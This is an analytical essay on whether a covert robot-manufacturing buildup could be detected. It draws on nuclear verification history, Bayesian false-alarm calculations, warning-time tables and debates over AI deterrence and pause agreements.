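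North Korea first said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on access, and North Korea received 600,000 tonnes of food aid, worth about the same amount. The inspection took place in May, nine months after the story appeared.

A team of 14 Americans spent two days in the underground complex in North Korea and crossed it several times by routes they chose themselves. They measured and filmed all the tunnels, most of which were still bare rock, and saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment in them. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's account. American experts concluded that the complex contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor. A second visit in May 2000 found the tunnels still empty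 (U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000)).

North Korea had time to remove equipment before the first visit, but it could not have reshaped the tunnels as easily, so their dimensions were the strongest evidence that the alarm about a reactor was false. Critics said that North Korea might still convert the site later, and the American experts agreed that this was possible with substantial changes. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. One defector said that they carried exhaust from an underground uranium mill 30 kilometres away, but that would be an extraordinary distance to carry exhaust.

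### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6, and later obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. In October 2002 most of the agencies called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded five months later, and investigators found that there was no such programme.

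The agencies could have checked whether the tubes suited rockets. The WMD Commission found that the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in Iraq's 81-millimetre Nasser rocket, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used the alloy in rockets too. Yet the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons judged this use highly unlikely. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government a year earlier.

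A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket, which Iraq had copied to make the Nasser. The agency rejected the suggestion in September 2002 on the grounds that it had already decided what the tubes were for.

Government scientists at Oak Ridge found that centrifuges made from the aluminium tubes Iraq sought could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Before 1991 Iraq had built a centrifuge with four to five times the capacity. Making one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 of the less efficient machines. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country pursuing its first bomb had operated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports that a programme that large would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, and that the Energy Department's experts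 saw no sign that Iraq was trying to buy them.

The strongest argument that the tubes were for centrifuges was that Iraq had asked for unusual precision and had paid up to $17.50 each, which some analysts considered expensive. But an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise tube. Engineers who copy a design they don't fully understand also often demand more precision than they need. After the war, investigators heard that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications because their rockets were inaccurate and their superiors wanted quick results. Some doubt remained about this explanation, since Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes made at home for the same rockets just before the war.

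The surprise of 1991 contributed heavily to the mistake, because analysts who had underestimated Iraq were determined not to do so again. When Iraq said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA told policymakers that this was probably a cover story. Analysts were therefore treating evidence against a nuclear programme as evidence of Iraqi deception, and almost nothing Iraq did could have disproved their theory.

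The other indicators did not correct the error. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited purchases of magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of former nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Africa. The sources who had reported the magnets said they were probably for missiles, and the main uranium report relied on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that administration officials played down both departments' dissent over the tubes.

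### How much carries over to factories

Uranium particles cling to surfaces, so nuclear inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cloths, and laboratories can tell from the particles whether anyone enriched uranium there. Traces inspectors collected in Iran suggested that some of the country's equipment had come from abroad. A robot factory leaves no comparable residue. An inspector could count the machines on the line, but could not take a sample that showed how many robots had already left or where they had gone.

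Inspectors at declared enrichment plants can also compare what they find with what the state has reported. Boyer describes random visits, four to twelve times a year at smaller plants, in which the operator must let inspectors in within two hours. Without a treaty on robot factories, a foreign government that suspected a hidden factory would have to bargain for entry, as the Americans did at Kumchang-ri, and would have no declaration to check its findings against.

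A secret programme can be smaller if a legal industry completes much of the production. Uranium for ordinary power stations is only about 3.5% uranium-235, but producing it takes almost two-thirds of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Boyer calculates that a hidden plant with 2,900 centrifuges could turn one diverted cylinder of this uranium into enough for a bomb in about five months. Starting from natural uranium, the plant would need three times as many centrifuges to work at a similar pace. A covert robot programme could likewise have open factories make the motors, gearboxes and batteries, and hide only the final assembly. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium cylinders to detect diversion, but there is no international count of gearboxes.

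A robot buildup should be easier to find than a secret weapons programme, mainly because it would be larger. A state that wants a few bombs can build one small hall and stop, but the reference case would need about 380,000 square metres of factory space for its first year, roughly 760 times the area of Habib's centrifuge plant. By the end of that year it would use nearly a thousand times as much power as the plant, even without new workplaces for the robots. A builder could split the buildup among many harmless-looking sites, but would then have to keep all of them secret.

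New technology could still make each site less conspicuous. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect AI and 3D printing to help states hide nuclear work, and better satellites and automated analysis of trade data to help others find it. They assume that commercial demand will steadily improve the tools for hiding, while detection will improve in bursts, usually after a failure such as the one exposed in Iraq in 1991. Their model's starting values are illustrative, so it can't predict which side will win.

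In a robot buildup, growth would eventually cancel out the savings from even a very large technical improvement. Suppose a new process cut the floor space and power needed for each robot to a fiftieth, as centrifuges did for the electricity used in uranium enrichment. A programme that doubled its output every year would be back to its original floor space and power use in less than six years.

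## Combining indicators, false alarms and warning time

Steady doubling is also the main reason to think that a large covert buildup could not stay hidden. The argument has four premises:

1. A buildup big enough to threaten other countries needs a great deal of floor space, power, parts and chips.
2. Using them leaves traces that outsiders can measure.
3. Those traces look different from the traces of ordinary industrial growth.
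4. Somebody recognises the difference while there is still time to respond.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about a state project to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They consider secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required" and expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so states could check whether a rival was running one.

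### Testing the premises

A robot programme's needs would be far more conspicuous in its fifth year than in its first. In the first year of the reference case, only the gearboxes would take a large share of world supply. Governments need time to react, so they have to notice the programme while its needs are still modest, even if a buildup that small is not yet dangerous.

Better technology would also slow the growth of those needs, since each new generation of chips does more work per watt. A state could power the data centre without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which suggests that a state could produce that much power covertly, though the data centre would still have to release its heat.

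A builder can hide many of the traces by converting old buildings, renting computing power abroad or buying parts from local suppliers. Each of these steps leaves a record with someone else, such as a landlord, a cloud company or a gearbox maker, but a foreign analyst may not have access to those records, especially if the host state is running the programme.

AI could also reduce the number of people who know enough to expose a secret project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies rather than robots, imagines a few scientists directing thousands of AI workers. Those workers could not leave the premises, and their managers could read everything they wrote and erase their memories. The company could move the researchers they replaced to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. The essay still rates a secret project as somewhat unlikely, partly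 because its computers and power supply would be hard to hide.

The third premise, that the traces differ from those of ordinary growth, is the weakest. The same essay notes that data centres serving consumers look much like data centres running powerful AI for a company's own use. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some weapons are easier to monitor than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and unlike anything civilian. Biotechnology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and it is spread through legitimate industry, so inspectors looking for weapons would also see unrelated commercial secrets. In these respects a robot factory is more like biotechnology than a missile silo, and the same would be true of robots working in existing factories. Katzke and Futerman's claim about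 superintelligence therefore gives little reassurance about a covert industrial buildup.

Defenders can reply that at some scale the traces stop looking ordinary, since no civilian company needs 160% of the world's planetary gearboxes. They can also reply that several ambiguous traces may be convincing together even when none is on its own.

Observers also need to recognise the difference early enough to respond. According to the essay on secret AI projects, most data-centre construction would probably happen before the dangerous phase begins, so the part visible from space would be over by the time anyone was alarmed. The essay also predicts that the public would dismiss an employee's warning as hype. A video of robots building robots might likewise be mistaken for an advertisement. But a robot programme would be easier to observe than an AI project in one respect, because it would keep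 building new factories for as long as it was growing.

### Bayes' rule and ten thousand factories

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a suspicion is correct once new evidence has come in. For a factory that sets off an alarm, it is

P(hidden | alarm) = P(alarm | hidden) × P(hidden) ÷ P(alarm)

Here P(hidden) is the *prior*, the probability, before anyone looks at the evidence, that the factory belongs to the programme. P(alarm | hidden) is the chance that a hidden site sets off the alarm. P(alarm) is the chance that a factory sets it off, whether it is hidden or innocent.

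Suppose a country has 10,000 large factories and exactly one belongs to a covert programme. An indicator flags hidden sites 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at 1% of innocent ones. The 90% figure comes from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors aim for roughly that chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to Allison and Herzog. The indicator would flag about 100 innocent factories and have a 90% chance of flagging the hidden one. The chance that a given flagged factory is the hidden site is therefore 0.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 0.9%.

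A more sensitive indicator would hardly help, since even if it never missed a hidden site, the chance that a flagged factory is one would rise only to 1%. Fewer false alarms would help a great deal, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 before a flagged factory was as likely to be a hidden site as not. No indicator of robot production is anywhere near that specific, except perhaps seeing the robots themselves.

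The example is also generous because it assumes that a hidden site exists. If there were only a 10% chance that the country had one, the probability for each flagged factory would fall to 0.09%. If investigators then visited all 100 and found no hidden site, the chance of a hidden programme would fall from 10% to about 1%, but not to zero, because the indicator misses one hidden site in ten. Officials could manage a hundred visits in their own country, but the United States needed months of negotiation to see one set of tunnels in North Korea.

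A tip helps much more than a better sensor would. If a defector could narrow the search to 50 factories, the same indicator would raise an average of about 0.5 false alarms, and a flagged factory would have a 65% chance of being the right one. This helps explain why informants exposed so many of the secret weapons programmes.

Nobody knows the right prior for a covert robot buildup, because there are no known cases. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a model of an arms inspection that combines many such probabilities to estimate how likely it is that the host is cheating. Experiments supplied the probabilities for the measuring equipment, but the modellers chose some of the others more or less arbitrarily. An analyst without a reliable prior can at least try several and see whether the conclusion changes.

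### Indicators that share a cause

Suppose a second indicator also catches 90% of hidden sites and raises false alarms at 1% of innocent ones. If the false alarms are independent, an innocent factory that sets off one indicator has a 1% chance of setting off the other. About one innocent factory in the country would trigger both, and the chance that a factory flagged by both is the hidden site would rise to 45%. But the hidden site would be more likely to go undetected, because it would have to set off both alarms.

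Different indicators often give false alarms for the same reason. For example, a new car-parts plant with a large power supply also has a warm roof and a lot of lorries. If 100 innocent factories set off one alarm and 30% of them also set off the other, 30 would remain under suspicion.

| Alarms required | Innocent factories flagged | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Chance that a flagged factory is the hidden site |
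|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Two, correlated | 30 | 81% | 2.6% |

An analyst who wrongly treated the correlated alarms as independent would report a 45% chance when the true figure was 2.6%.

Several signatures of the reference case are closely correlated. Power and heat are almost the same measurement, and floor space tends to increase with both. An ordinary boom in robot making would raise orders for gearboxes, magnets and chips together, so these indicators would be least independent in the industry where a covert programme would hide. Combining indicators from unrelated sources, such as gearbox orders and a report from an employee, is more informative. Analysts can still create a correlation by interpreting every item in light of one theory, as they did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

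Correlation can also help an observer who models it. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) simulates a uranium enrichment plant that secretly diverts a kilogram of weapons-grade material in about one in five shipments. The plant raises its power use by only 1% on average during those shipments, enough to keep them from taking noticeably longer. Because the measurements normally move together, the study finds that checking each separately loses much of the information, and that acceptable detection requires testing them jointly.

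For robot factories, the joint test might compare a site's electricity supply with the size of its car park. A large power supply and a small car park are each common, but the combination is less so. It would become more common as legitimate manufacturers automated, so analysts would have to keep updating the baseline.

### When each signature would give warning

*Warning time* is the time between recognising a buildup and the point at which a response would be too late. The tables below set that point at ten million robots. Working around the clock, they could put in more hours than the roughly 12.5 million people who work in American manufacturing. The reference case would reach ten million after 6.7 years.

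The calculation also needs a limit for each signature, beyond which ordinary variation no longer explains it. Nobody has measured these limits for robot production, so the ones here are assumptions based on uncertainties in the underlying figures. The limit for gearboxes is 40% of current world output, because the legitimate market is growing so quickly that a smaller share might pass for ordinary orders. The limit for factory space is two million square metres, about as much as CNN found had been added at Chinese missile sites over nearly six years.

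Recognition and agreement also take time. Reuters exposed the rerouted antimony trade seven months after China's export ban, and nine months passed between the first public report on the North Korean tunnels and the inspection. These delays total 16 months, rounded up to 18 in the tables. Investigators took much longer to trace many of Russia's machine tools, but an intelligence agency with a good source might need far less time.

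| Signature | Assumed limit of ordinary variation | Passes the limit (years) | Recognised and agreed (years) | Warning time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 40% of current world output | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Robot-factory floor space | 2 million m² | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| AI chips, at one H100-equivalent per robot | 1 million with no known owner | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Electricity, in a country like China | 1% of national use | 6.1 | 7.6 | none |
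| Magnets | 5% of current world output | 6.9 | 8.4 | none |

The table leaves out heat because adding more roofs does not make each roof warmer. Exhaust gas depends on how the builder generates power. The chip figure applies only if the computing grows with the fleet, because a data centre that stayed at 100 megawatts would never pass the limit.

If insiders leaked at a rate of one a year per thousand people, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be an even chance that at least one of the permanent staff talked within about six months. A leak that early would give more than four years of warning, even after the 18-month lag, but governments might not believe a single source.

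Gearboxes give by far the longest warning, but this result is fragile. If ordinary production grew as fast as Denain and Rivière expect, the programme would not pass the limit until year four, and the warning would shrink from 3.2 years to 1.2. A builder that cut its own gears would remove this signature. A government that insisted on a second sign before acting would have less than two years' warning, because it would have to wait for floor space or chips.

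The growth rate matters just as much. The next table changes only the doubling time, keeping the first year's output at 100,000 robots and the lag at 18 months.

| | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million robots after | 4.1 years | 6.7 years | 14.3 years |
| Warning from gearboxes | 1.1 years | 3.2 years | 8.8 years |
| Warning from floor space | 0.4 years | 1.8 years | 4.6 years |
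| Warning from AI chips | 0.1 years | 1.7 years | 7.2 years |
| Warning from electricity | none | none | none |
| Warning from magnets | none | none | none |

Magnets give no warning even at the slowest rate. Magnet use depends on annual robot production, and a slow programme accumulates ten million robots without making very many in any one year. The ordinary magnet market would also have 14 years to grow.

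An 18-month lag matters more the faster the programme grows. During it, yearly output grows by about 40% if it doubles every three years, nearly threefold if it doubles every year, and eightfold if it doubles every six months. Better sensors would also help less against a fast programme. Halving the smallest output that analysts can detect gives one more doubling time of warning, which is three years in the slow case but only six months in the fast one. Against the fast programme, cutting six months from the lag would therefore help as much as making the indicator twice as sensitive. It might well be cheaper too, because much of the lag is time governments spend deciding what to believe.

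### Threatening to sabotage what one sees

In AI policy, people disagree about what a government could do with its warning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect that no great power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it. They predict that states would disable threatening projects, and that the threat of this would deter anyone from starting one. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

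MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens. A state would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. To do any of this at the right moment, it has to know how far the rival's project has got.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states could easily raise false alarms or miss real threats. For example, American officials might notice China stockpiling chips and order an attack when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that made fewer chips necessary. Arnold cites the American surprise at R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less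 than its American rivals. Spying to reduce the uncertainty could make matters worse, because the agents who monitor a project can also steal from it.

Other critics focus on the threat itself. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI mostly lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear line that nobody may cross, attacks that everyone can see coming and certainty about who launched them. A rival can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and a sabotage attack might fail or provoke the retaliation it was meant to avoid. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that the proposed red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before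 a rival reached it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that talks, agreed steps of escalation and verification would make mistakes less likely than in an unstructured race. They also think a vague red line can still work. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They say most projections give rivals months or years to act after AI begins to do AI research on its own, and that today's leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily.

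The reply about races in general is right that a government without a doctrine of sabotage could panic too, but a doctrine that tells governments to act on indicators makes the false-alarm rate matter more. In the worked example, two independent alarms gave a 45% chance of having found the hidden factory. A government that attacked on that evidence would hit an innocent factory slightly more often than the hidden one. If the alarms were correlated, it would nearly always hit an innocent one.

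The case for sabotaging a covert robot programme is mixed. A physical buildup should give more warning than an AI project in which the decisive step is a new algorithm. But the programme could be spread among dozens of ordinary plants, and there is no obvious red line because factories in which robots help to make robots are already legal and likely to become common. The data centre would be the best single target, although the robots' onboard chips could keep them doing routine work without it.

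A state that expected sabotage would also protect itself against it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, therefore want to rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem resilient so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. A country resilient enough to cope with a rival's head start would not need to detect hidden factories so early.

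### An agreement whose warning time shrinks

Rivals could also agree to hold back and check on each other. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such an agreement between two countries that pause the development of advanced AI, one of them six months behind the other, and asks how long the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly carried on.

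A follower that broke the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the leader's six-month lead because about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles every year. A follower that broke the agreement after a year would therefore begin with twice the research capacity and catch up in 8.6 months. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

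A fixed standard for detection would become inadequate over time. If inspectors promised to find any violation within a year, that would be just good enough on the first day. But if a violation began in month 12, inspectors could find it ten months later, meeting the standard, and the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Gan then works out how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. A country is tempted to cheat if it expects to escape detection until it is ahead. In the worked example, complying is the better choice as long as the chance of discovery within the response window is at least 32%, so deterrence does not require near-certain detection. As the window shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% requires faster detection, which costs more. After 18.9 months the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. If computing power doubled every three months,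 that point would come after 10.9 months. A two-month delay in responding would have the same effect, while halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that losing the lead during the pause is decisive. In the same model, a leader that waited for the pause to end after 36 months would still finish first. The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI research.

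If an agreement limited military robots but left civilian factories free to grow, warning time would shrink as civilian capacity grew. Suppose a country would need a million military robots to threaten its neighbours, and its civilian factories can make 500,000 robots a year. If it secretly switched them all to military production, it would need two years to build the million. After two more doublings of civilian capacity, it would need six months, even if it had obeyed the agreement until then and owned no military robots.

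### What inspectors learn by looking

Exposing secrets to inspectors may be a bigger drawback of monitoring than the money and staff that Gan counts. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building and satellites cannot tell them apart, as would normally be the case in a robot factory.

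An inspector who wanted to know how many robots a plant had made could ask to see its electricity records, its gearbox delivery records and its production line. The electricity records would also show when the plant was idle, and the delivery records would show its suppliers and which of them a saboteur should attack first. A competitor might value knowledge of the production line more than the robots. A state with no hidden programme would therefore have good reasons to refuse all three requests, so a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt.

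Better analysis does not necessarily ease the problem. Daley, who writes about monitoring AI computing, warns that AI can infer more from harmless-looking data than the inspected state meant to disclose, and that AI systems a few years later may infer still more from the same data. A state that fears this will release less. The inspectors will then be less certain, and critics in their home countries will demand more intrusive access, which gives the inspected state more to fear.

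Daley wants monitoring systems to answer the inspectors' question without revealing other secrets, and to let the inspected state confirm what the systems have recorded. Nuclear inspectors have built similar devices for warheads, called "information barriers" and modelled in *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, which measure an object's radiation but show only whether it passes a test. A robot factory might have a sealed counter at the loading dock that reported how many robots left but nothing about how they were made. A rival could still tell from that number how fast the country could mobilise, and a hidden factory would have no counter. Daley considers it unproven that any such system would keep the answer separate from the secrets against a hostile state.

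### Three inspections or seven

How much uncertainty to accept is ultimately a political decision, as it was in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would need on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept, not on seismology. Each side also knew that inspectors could spy.

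Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors picked tremors at random. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A government that demanded near-certainty would have found both quotas inadequate, but one that wanted only to make cheating not worth the risk might have accepted seven inspections or even fewer. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection was enough to do that.

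The talks on a complete ban failed, partly for this reason. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category for which inspections mattered.

Political opponents can make real doubts look decisive. Daley takes the example of decoupling from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In decoupling, a state muffles a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the work left. Seismology could narrow but not settle the disagreement between opponents of a test ban, who assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest, and supporters, who stressed how hard cheating would be to carry out.

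An agreement on robot factories would raise the same dispute. A government could insist that inspectors be able to find any hidden plant making 10,000 robots a year, which would require them to enter thousands of ordinary factories. Or it could accept that it might miss such a plant and look only for those ten or twenty times larger, which inspectors might detect from gearbox records. The second standard would be much cheaper and expose fewer secrets, but a country could keep a hidden programme just below the limit, hold on to the robots, and wait for a chance to expand quickly.

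Daley suggests that rivals test their monitoring methods together before negotiating, so that they at least share the same facts. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The programme in the reference case would pass ten million robots in less time than that, even if robot output doubled only every three years.
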